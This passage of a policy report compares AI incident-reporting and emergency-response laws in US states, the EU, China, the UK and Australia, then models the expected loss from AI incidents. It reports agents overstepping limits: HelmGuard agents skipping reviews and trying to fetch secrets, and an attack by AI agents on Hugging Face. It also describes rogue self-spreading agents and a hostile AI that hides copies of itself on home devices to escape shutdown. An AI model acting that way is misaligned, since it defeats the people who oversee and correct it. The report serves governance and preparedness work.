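Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns that much in about 26 minutes. A penalty of that size is unlikely to change such a company's decision about whether to report, though the embarrassment of a public lawsuit might.

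The office's first annual report is due from January 2027, so there is no official count of incidents for the law's first year. The report will contain only anonymised totals, and the individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether a low total reflects safe models, a narrow definition or companies that didn't report.

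Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in carrying out the Act will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. One of those choices is what to do on the day a report arrives, which the Act leaves almost entirely to the office's staff.

### What California kept and dropped from SB 1047

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stronger bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 has the same weakness, since it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue.

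Legislators also kept the idea of written safety plans, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. They dropped most of the provisions that would have allowed someone to stop a dangerous model:

- SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely before they began training it. SB 53 has no such requirement.
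- SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Under SB 53, a company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, but the Act doesn't forbid it to release the model whatever they found.
- SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits. SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors.
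- SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters check their customers' identities and be able to cut off their computing power. SB 53 places no duties on them.

The deadline for an ordinary incident report also rose from 72 hours in SB 1047 to 15 days in SB 53, and the penalties shrank. For a violation that caused serious harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limit would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

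Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53. The law's supporters can reply that it follows the advice of the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that the group's policy blueprint recommended gathering evidence and standardising disclosures over prescribing controls. These accounts can both be true. Gathering evidence first is reasonable when nobody knows which controls work, but the ability to shut a model down is useful whatever the evidence shows.

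### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments of March 2026 aligned the act with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version does not require independent audits or protect whistleblowers.

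Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same four kinds of incident, and the same thresholds for computation and revenue, almost word for word. They differ mainly in who is told about an incident, how soon, and who checks the company's work.

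| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
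| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks from 2028 |

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report by continuing to investigate.

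New York put its new AI office in a financial regulator, which already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours and is used to questioning powerful companies. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended Act, lets the office write rules and consider requiring more information after an incident, and makes large developers pay for running it. The regulator has no ambulances or emergency shelters, and the office has to call emergency managers itself if it needs them. The Act allows but doesn't require the office to share reports with other government bodies, taking into account how severe the incident is and whether the danger is continuing.

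Illinois comes closest to combining emergency management with supervision. Its emergency agency and attorney general get the report simultaneously, so officials can begin helping victims and investigating the company at the same time. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

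Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audits the first independent safety audits of frontier models that any state has required. That description is a little generous, because the auditor must check whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, which include following its own framework. An auditor could approve a company that followed a weak framework, even if its model was dangerous.

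### Whether federal law will override the states

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. By mid-October 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier model safety that would pre-empt the three state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but one issued in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Government Technology reported that states that don't comply risk losing broadband funding that Congress had approved.

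Supporters of pre-emption argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state, and that meeting 50 sets of rules would waste money and slow American companies down. National security is also mainly a federal responsibility. Federal officials have access to classified intelligence about who might misuse a model, which an emergency manager in Illinois probably lacks. California's legislators evidently see the value of uniform rules, because SB 53 prevents the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

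Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress has had years to act. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI has suggested that the states are laying the foundation for a national standard, according to Engadget.

The complaint about conflicting rules is weak for these three laws. A company can satisfy all three on incident reporting by meeting the 72-hour deadline and sending each report to every relevant agency. The complaint would be stronger if other states adopted different definitions. The argument about expertise is better, but it is a reason to pass a good federal law, not to remove the state laws first.

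To avoid duplicate reporting, the states can already let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. In California, a company that did this would no longer have to send its reports to the state, so the Office of Emergency Services might hear about fewer incidents. New York would still require a copy. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. But Congress could override all of these arrangements, and by its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

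### Four EU systems that run side by side

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Other European laws put duties on the hospitals, power companies and governments that would have to cope with the consequences.

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, water, transport and cloud computing to manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. It also requires each member state to name authorities for managing large cyber crises and to write a response plan. AI development isn't one of the listed sectors, but some developers are covered because they also run cloud services.

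The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, adopted on the same day, is an example of all-hazards planning. It covers hazards other than cyberattacks, including natural disasters, accidents and sabotage. Governments identify the operators of essential services, and those operators must assess their risks and prepare for disruption.

The Union Civil Protection Mechanism lets a country that can't cope with a disaster ask others for help, such as firefighting aircraft or medical teams. The European Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre arranges this help around the clock. The mechanism defines a disaster as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property, so it could cover one caused by AI.

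| EU law | Who must report | Who receives the report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national AI authorities | Without undue delay; two days for a serious infrastructure disruption under the Code of Practice |
| NIS2 | Covered organisation | National cyber-response team or regulator | 24 hours |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Critical operator | National authority | 24 hours, unless operationally unable |
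| Union Civil Protection Mechanism | National government, if a disaster could affect other countries | Those countries and, if the effects could be significant, the Commission | Without delay |

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published the Preparedness Union Strategy in March 2025 to help make such systems work together. It calls for planning across all hazards and all parts of government, and proposes a crisis hub at the Commission to improve coordination. But it is a policy document, so it doesn't require the AI Office or anyone else to share a report.

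### Whether a report to the AI Office reaches crisis managers

A report to the AI Office does not automatically reach crisis managers under any of these laws. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to inform the AI Office and, where appropriate, national competent authorities. These authorities supervise AI products or oversee the organisations that certify them. The Act does not require the AI Office to alert the Emergency Response Coordination Centre, the national cyber-response teams or the EU's network for managing cyber crises.

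EU legislators had already written such a rule into NIS2, which requires the authorities that receive incident reports from critical operators to share the information with their counterparts under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The AI Act contains no equivalent requirement.

If a general-purpose model started disconnecting power stations, as in the earlier example, the grid operator would have to send its national cyber-response team or regulator an early warning within 24 hours. The model's developer, if it followed the Code of Practice, would have up to two days to tell the AI Office. No provision requires anyone to connect the operator's report on the blackout with the developer's report on the model. If several countries lost power, each national team might investigate its own operator for some time before realising that the operators all used the same model.

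Officials at the AI Office could phone the coordination centre. Both are part of the Commission, so sharing a report is much easier than it would be between two governments. The Commission could also adopt an internal rule, without new legislation, that urgent reports go to the centre at once. Until it does, sending them depends on someone in the AI Office recognising an emergency and knowing whom to tell.

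### Reporting and response

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, argues that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it. SB 53 supports this claim. Its preamble describes incident reporting as a way for the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", but the Act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power over the developer. New York's legislators copied most of that sentence but left out the words about assessing and responding, so their version describes both laws more accurately.

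Reporting laws can also contribute to the response to an incident. A developer is often the only organisation that can fix its model, and the state laws require large developers to write down how they will respond to incidents and then follow their plans. In the EU, the AI Office can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, but it has difficulty acting quickly because it normally has to gather evidence and hear the company's side first.

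NIS2 shows that a law can connect the two more closely. A national cyber-response team that receives an early warning must reply without undue delay, within 24 hours if possible. It must give initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage and further technical support. An AI law could copy this procedure, but the agency would need staff who could give useful advice about a malfunctioning model. Few emergency offices are likely to have them, so a legislature that wanted a quick response would also have to fund specialists.

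## Emergency and resilience law extended to AI: China, the United Kingdom, Australia and the US government

Governments can also extend an existing emergency system or set of cybersecurity rules to AI. China has done this the most, although it also has AI-specific rules. Britain is amending a cybersecurity bill. Australia and the US federal government rely mainly on crisis plans, which can organise officials but can't impose obligations on AI companies.

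### China's emergency system

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. Officials already had a system to build on. The Emergency Response Law divides work on natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest what each phase could involve for AI:

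- Prevention and preparedness: developers adopt safety frameworks and set up a direct line to the authorities.
- Monitoring and early warning: developers test their models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while cloud companies look for signs that a model is copying itself.
- Response and rescue: developers fix the fault or cut off access to the model, including for their own staff, and report what happened.
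- Recovery and reconstruction: investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and staff rehearse past incidents and near misses.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security next to earthquakes and calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" in every area it lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The list is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it also includes network data security, and a ministry could take "AI security" to mean little more than data leaks. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document, is better evidence. It discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and officials made preventing loss of control one of its principles when they updated it in September 2025.

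TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, gives companies more detailed advice in a technical guide, also from September 2025. The guide sorts security incidents involving generative AI into ten categories, taken from an existing national standard, and four levels of severity. It covers attacks that use AI and attacks on AI, such as tampering with a model or hiding a backdoor in it.

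The guide uses the same four phases as the law. Companies that offer generative AI services should prepare for emergencies and monitor their models' inputs and outputs, preferably with automated tools. When they find an emergency, they should act quickly and afterwards assess how well they responded.

Severity levels help officials decide how large a response an incident needs. They are less useful if a developer discovers that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, because there is no incident to grade yet. Preventing harm from such a model depends on China's other AI rules.

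### What China's AI rules leave out

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must register its model and pass a security assessment. It must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to test for and calls for records of the training data and a plan for monitoring the service. In October 2025, legislators added language on AI risk monitoring and assessment to the Cybersecurity Law.

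In one respect these rules are stricter than California's SB 53. A Chinese company has to pass an assessment before it releases a model, while SB 53 lets a developer release a model whatever its own risk assessment found. But the Chinese assessment mainly covers content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, so a model could pass it and still give expert help with a nerve agent.

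Zhang and colleagues would fill this gap by adding two conditions for registration. A developer would have to maintain a safety framework, and its model would have to pass tests for catastrophic risks. In the framework, the developer would have to at least identify several dangerous levels of ability beyond the current model's and specify the safeguards it would add at each. The regulator could use existing tests, such as those of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute.

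The proposal has some precedent. Under a February 2024 draft of the security standard, developers were to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological and chemical weapons. But tying the new duties to registration would still leave a gap, because the current rules apply to services for the public. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research might not have to register it.

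Voluntary efforts address some of the same issues. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a model framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model approaching a yellow line would need more protection and oversight, and one that crossed a red line could face limits on release or further development. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but hasn't published the results.

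Zhang and colleagues see this problem outside China too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. Zhang and colleagues also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, which they see as a reason to put such commitments into binding rules.

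They acknowledge that safety frameworks work best against dangers that somebody has thought to test for. A company that checks its own work may also report too little. The emergency system must therefore still handle failures that no framework predicted.

The response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 gives some idea of how Chinese officials handle a new AI hazard. Technology companies and local governments had rapidly adopted the agent. The national cyber-response team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security. An industry alliance advised organisations to monitor the agent for abnormal behaviour and shut down any risks they found.

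The response was fast, but it mostly involved organisations that the state already controls. It shows little about how officials would deal with a private developer that had lost control of a model on its own computers.

### How Britain's cybersecurity bill came to cover AI

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill began as an update to 2018 rules on the computer systems behind essential services, such as energy, health and drinking water. Ministers introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It would extend the rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raise fines.

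The bill resembles the EU's NIS2 directive but is narrower and less prescriptive, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The law firm also says that the organisations the bill brings into regulation are covered if they provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. This became important once ministers wanted to reach AI developers, since the leading ones are mostly American or Chinese.

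At first, the bill treated an AI failure like any other computer failure. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, explained to a parliamentary committee in January that regulators would judge an incident's significance by its effects, such as how many people lost a service, for how long, and over how large an area. If an AI system at a water company failed in a way nobody had seen before, the company might report a short local disruption without mentioning the AI. Another water company using the same model could then have the same failure, even though it was predictable from the first.

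PauseAI UK wanted new kinds of AI failure to count towards an incident's significance, even if someone had prevented the damage. It also wanted the national cyber-response team to pass the technical details within 72 hours to the AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing advanced AI. The group has an interest in making AI look dangerous, but its proposal would be useful even if most failures turn out to be minor, because minor failures can reveal, with little harm, a fault that other systems share.

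It also asked for a tested way to shut down a faulty AI system and a fallback to take over its work. Without a fallback, an operator might keep a compromised system running to avoid a blackout. A minister would face the same choice, which is a good reason to deal with fallbacks before shutdown powers.

Parliament did not finish the bill before its session ended. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 confirmed that the bill would carry over into the next session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). The government rejected peers' calls for a kill switch in September, but by then it was also preparing for AI agents that acted beyond their instructions.

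Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the bill could protect essential services against loss of control as well as AI-enabled hacking (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Officials were also developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. He described these as first steps, so Britain evidently had no finished plan for such an incident.

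Other measures in the statement needed no new law. In two pilot programmes, government staff had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work. Such repairs help protect against both human attackers and AI agents. He also said that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the companies and the US government to keep its access. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access by law.

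### What the British clause on AI agents would do

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, one week after Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation (rules they make under an Act) and would consult industry.

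Miller writes in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC, that the government could gather information about an incident if it was caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Smith describes a much broader power, with wide discretion to inspect companies and order tests, and sanctions for companies that refuse.

Miller criticises the bill for doing too little, while Smith worries that it gives ministers too much power with too little scrutiny. Telecompaper's summary is closer to Miller's account, but when ministers write the detailed rules, they could still give themselves something like the powers Smith describes. Companies therefore can't yet tell which records they would have to hand over, or whether they would have to run new tests.

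The clause could reach a foreign developer through its customers. Smith explains that if a British energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. The same could happen if the customer uses a product built on an open-weight model. Anybody can download the weights of such a model, so its developer may not know that the customer exists.

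Designation as a critical supplier does not automatically bring many duties. PauseAI UK noted in January that the bill let regulators designate these suppliers without setting any baseline duties for them. A duty to answer questions would also be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Britain, but a developer that wants to keep its British customers would have good reason to cooperate.

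The package would limit information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These include the home countries of most leading developers but not China, so British officials might be unable to warn the Chinese authorities about a fault in a Chinese model that had just failed at a British power company.

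Smith expected Parliament to have only one real chance to examine the clause, on 26 October. MPs discussed the bill again in late November but did not settle what the clause means. According to Miller, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of something the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

An example should have been easy to find, since Miller says people widely regard the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. The minister may have been cautious because courts can use statements in Parliament to interpret a law. But a company that has to decide quickly whether its agent's behaviour is covered needs a clearer answer.

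### Near misses and missing oversight

A near miss is an incident that someone stops before it does damage. Narayan had given near-miss reporting as an example of what the government wanted to improve, but Miller says companies would report near misses voluntarily under the bill, if at all.

He gives an example from HelmGuard, the security company where he is chief technology officer. When its staff began monitoring their own AI agents, they found the agents had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. The unwanted actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a person checking only the result would probably have missed them.

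HelmGuard benefits if other companies worry about their agents. Miller gives no figures for how often this happened, but his legal point does not depend on them. The agent that tried to get the secrets caused no incident, so nobody would have had to report the attempt, although the same agent might succeed at a company with weaker defences.

California's law has a similar gap. Under Ortega's proposal, the attempt alone would require a report if the developer had claimed that its agent would not try to steal secrets.

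Miller also objects to the word "loss". He argues that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, so a business that lets an agent work unwatched might claim that the clause does not apply to it. A court might well reject that claim, since the business has at least lost control of the agent. Parliament could remove the doubt by adding "or absence" to the definition.

### The Prime Minister's commitments of 30 November

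In late November, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he said that officials had taken services offline as a precaution, that payments were continuing, and that there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

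The attack exposed a limit of the bill that PauseAI UK had criticised in January. The bill's new duties cover private companies that run essential services but leave out most of the public sector. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government also promised another amendment. That amendment would only commit it to reviewing whether government services should be covered, so a department could remain outside the rules long after the bill became law.

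Burnham has also committed to chairing a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government also promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December.

Burnham's most ambitious proposals are international. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would have four aims: that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; that independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and that the public can trust AI to do good and criminals can't get hold of it.

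In Britain, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the AI Security Institute, so he still relied partly on their cooperation. The institute had written to him that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. If the government takes this warning seriously, it has a reason to make independent checks compulsory at home before asking the rest of the G20 to accept them.

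Parliament had not passed the bill when Burnham spoke. Even after it does, companies will have to wait for consultation and further rules to learn what the AI clause requires of them.

ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* reports that the House of Lords National Resilience Committee found the UK's wider emergency plans outdated and the country underprepared. The committee recommended appointing a Cabinet minister for national resilience and a chief resilience officer. Peers had asked for a chief risk officer in 2021, so the problem predates the recent worry about AI agents.

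### Australia's general crisis framework

Australia has chosen to rely on its existing laws and institutions. The National AI Plan of December 2025 did not adopt an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. For an AI crisis, the plan relies on the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, which covers every kind of hazard.

Australia's crisis management framework sets out which ministers and agencies lead in different kinds of crisis, and how coordination increases as a crisis becomes more severe. The National Emergency Management Agency can bring together federal and state officials, companies and charities to find out what people need and who can provide it. If an AI failure shut down supermarkets' payment systems, these arrangements would help get food and cash to people even if no one yet understood the model.

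But the framework is a policy, so it puts no duties on developers and gives officials no new legal powers. Officials would have to use another law to give a company orders. The government has also created an AI Safety Institute to test AI systems and advise regulators. The institute could help officials understand a failure, but its advisory role doesn't let it compel a developer to hand over records.

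The first argument for a dedicated AI crisis plan is that it could settle in advance who leads the response. If an AI agent disrupted hospital software, the event could be a cyber incident, a health emergency and a product fault at once. Three agencies might each have a reasonable claim to lead, or each assume that another was leading. The plan could also settle who would call the developer, probably in California, and who could judge whether its answers made sense.

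Australia already has plans for particular hazards under its general framework, including one for falling space debris, and AI seems at least as likely to need its own plan. But a government that wrote a plan for every new technology would soon have more plans than its staff could rehearse, and many AI incidents will look like ordinary cyberattacks at first. A short AI supplement to the cyber plan would avoid most of the duplication. It would need a separate section on loss of control, which may happen without an attack.

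### US playbooks for cyber incidents

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly tells agencies to include AI in their existing procedures for cyber incidents. It calls for changes to two playbooks that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in 2021, one for responding to incidents and one for fixing vulnerabilities. Agencies' security chiefs would have to consult their chief AI officers, among others. The plan also calls for standards bodies to consider AI when they prepare guidance for incident response teams, and for a centre where companies and officials can share information about AI threats.

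The incident playbook takes an agency through preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a review afterwards. Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to process benefit claims, and the agent starts altering records without being asked. Security staff may not notice, because the agent is using its own valid password and no intruder has entered the network. Once they notice, they can contain the problem by closing the agent's account and restore the records from a backup.

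Eradication is harder. After an ordinary attack, staff remove the intruder's software and repair the weakness that let it in, but with an AI model the fault may lie in its training, which only the developer can change. Although the agency can stop using the model, other customers would still be exposed unless the developer acted or somebody warned them.

Consulting an AI officer should make such faults easier to recognise, but it would not solve two other problems. The 2021 playbook was designed for confirmed malicious activity, while an AI agent can do harm without any human attacker. It also covers only civilian federal agencies and their systems, so it gives no guidance on a model that has escaped from a private laboratory. Updating the playbooks is inexpensive and sensible, but it mainly prepares the government for incidents involving the AI it uses.

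The four approaches compare as follows.

| | Legal basis | Trigger | Duties on developers | Power to give orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Emergency Response Law and national plan, with separate binding rules for generative AI | An emergency; for the AI rules, offering certain services to the public | Registration and a security assessment before public release; the 2025 emergency guide is advice | General emergency powers; regulators can also keep an unapproved service off the market |
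| United Kingdom | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet passed on 30 November 2026 | An incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent | Providing information and, on Smith's reading, testing models | Inspection and sanctions on Smith's reading; the government rejected a dedicated AI kill switch |
| Australia | Crisis Management Framework, a government policy | Any crisis that needs national coordination | None | None in the framework itself |
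| US government | AI Action Plan and CISA playbooks, both executive policy | Malicious cyber activity affecting civilian federal agencies | None | None over developers in the playbooks |

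## Whether harm from AI can be contained after it begins

Australia's crisis framework and the American playbooks are useful only if officials can still limit the damage once an AI incident has begun. If they usually can, governments have good reason to spend on general preparedness; otherwise, duties that apply before a model's release matter much more. Much of the disagreement between supporters of general and AI-specific law is about whether officials can usually contain the harm.

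### A formula for expected loss

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to examine:

expected loss = p × (1 − r) × L

Here p is the chance that a harmful event happens in a given period, L is the loss if nobody responds, and r is the share of that loss that a response averts. Prevention lowers p, and preparedness raises r. In the table, p starts at 2 percent and L is 1,000 units. All the numbers are illustrative.

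| Measures in place | p | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0 | 20 |
| Prevention that halves p | 1% | 0 | 10 |
| Response that averts half the loss | 2% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Both | 1% | 0.5 | 5 |

Prevention or response alone saves 10 units, but adding the second measure saves only 5 more. This is because prevention would already have halved the chance of an event, or response would already have halved the loss from one.

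A second measure may still be worth buying, depending on its cost, which the formula leaves out. Suppose raising r to 0.5 through better response costs 3 units, and halving p through prevention costs 8. A government should start with response, which saves 10 units. Adding prevention would then save only 5 more, less than it costs.

The answer changes if r stays near zero. If even the best response could avert only 5 percent of the loss, preparedness would reduce the expected loss from 20 to 19, while halving p would reduce it to 10. If responders could avert 95 percent of the loss, preparedness would reduce the expected loss to 1, and halving p would then reduce it by only another 0.5.

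The formula also omits any harm caused by the response itself. Gruetzemacher warns that an emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. If a response averted half the loss but caused 200 units of damage, the expected loss would be 14 instead of 10. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can cope with it, so food reserves and backup power could make the response faster as well as less harmful.

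Some duties on developers raise r instead of lowering p. For example, a law that makes a company build a working off switch helps officials limit the damage from a malfunctioning model, though it doesn't prevent the malfunction. Comparing prevention with response is therefore not quite the same as comparing AI-specific law with general law.

### Cyberattacks by AI agents

Response is most likely to work against a cyberattack, at least while the AI agent runs on computers that somebody can identify. The company that runs the agent can suspend it, and a hospital can isolate its network and restore records from backups. But nobody can take back stolen data or undo the harm to a patient who missed urgent treatment. In this case r is probably well above zero but below 1.

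*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated crisis run with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competing model appeared with equal abilities, few safeguards and open weights. The officials then lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

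The officials also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. A government could, with little effort, set that threshold before a real attack.

An American exercise reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gave a bleaker result. In its four runs, participants playing the president's security advisers faced a scenario in which rogue AI agents attack computers around the world. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Many thought that if a rogue agent was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. The result suggests that r falls as an attack spreads, but it doesn't show that response fails in general, because the designers had decided how far the agent would spread.

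A delay of a few hours can make harm from AI much harder to contain. If an agent's copies doubled every hour, a team that acted after six hours would face 64 copies, and one that acted after 12 hours would face 4,096. Chatham House, a London think tank, found that the scale of harm in earlier crises often depended on the speed of the response. It recommends emergency powers with predefined triggers and judicial limits, and rapid-response teams shared between allies.

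### Help with a biological weapon

An AI company can do little once a user has learned how to make a pathogen. It can close the account, but the user keeps the knowledge. From then on, containment depends on police, laboratories, hospitals and vaccine makers, most of whom already work under general emergency law.

Whether harm can be contained also depends on the weapon. Anthrax rarely passes between people, and early antibiotics can save many of those exposed. With a contagious pathogen, responders have more time to reduce the total harm, but the total could be far larger. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain authorised its first vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. A deadlier virus that spread as quickly could kill a great many people in that time.

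Prevention is also imperfect. The AI safety company Gray Swan found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Someone who got past these safeguards would still face controls on laboratories and dangerous materials.

The large potential loss, L, is a reason to pay for both prevention and response. If L were 100,000 units instead of 1,000, adding the second measure would save 500 units instead of 5. A government could therefore justify spending heavily on laboratories and vaccines even if it already had strict rules for AI developers.

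### Loss of control

Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. He divides the costly cases by whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. In the impossible cases, r may be close to zero.

One proposal for containing some harms from AI after they begin is to use automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. For example, if several AI systems were competing for electricity faster than people could follow, a breaker could end the problem by disconnecting them from one another. Governments and companies could install such breakers now with fairly little political difficulty.

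A hostile system would require progressively harsher steps, such as isolating it, then cutting networks and computing power, and in the worst case shutting off electricity. Even then, containing the system would not be enough. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on people's home devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the authorities relax their restrictions. Officials might believe they had prevented most of the harm, then discover weeks later that they had only delayed it.

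He thinks preparation could make containment costly rather than impossible in some cases, for example by giving people physical controls that can rapidly shut down energy infrastructure. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if defenders could stop a superintelligent system whenever it tried to do harm, even open-source AI would no longer be an existential risk. That follows from the formula, since almost nothing is lost when r is close to 1, but nobody has shown that defenders could do this.

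*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) plots 12 scenarios from earlier research by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Persistence is close to the opposite of r. The plot helps planners compare scenarios, but its scales are arbitrary, so it doesn't give a value for r.

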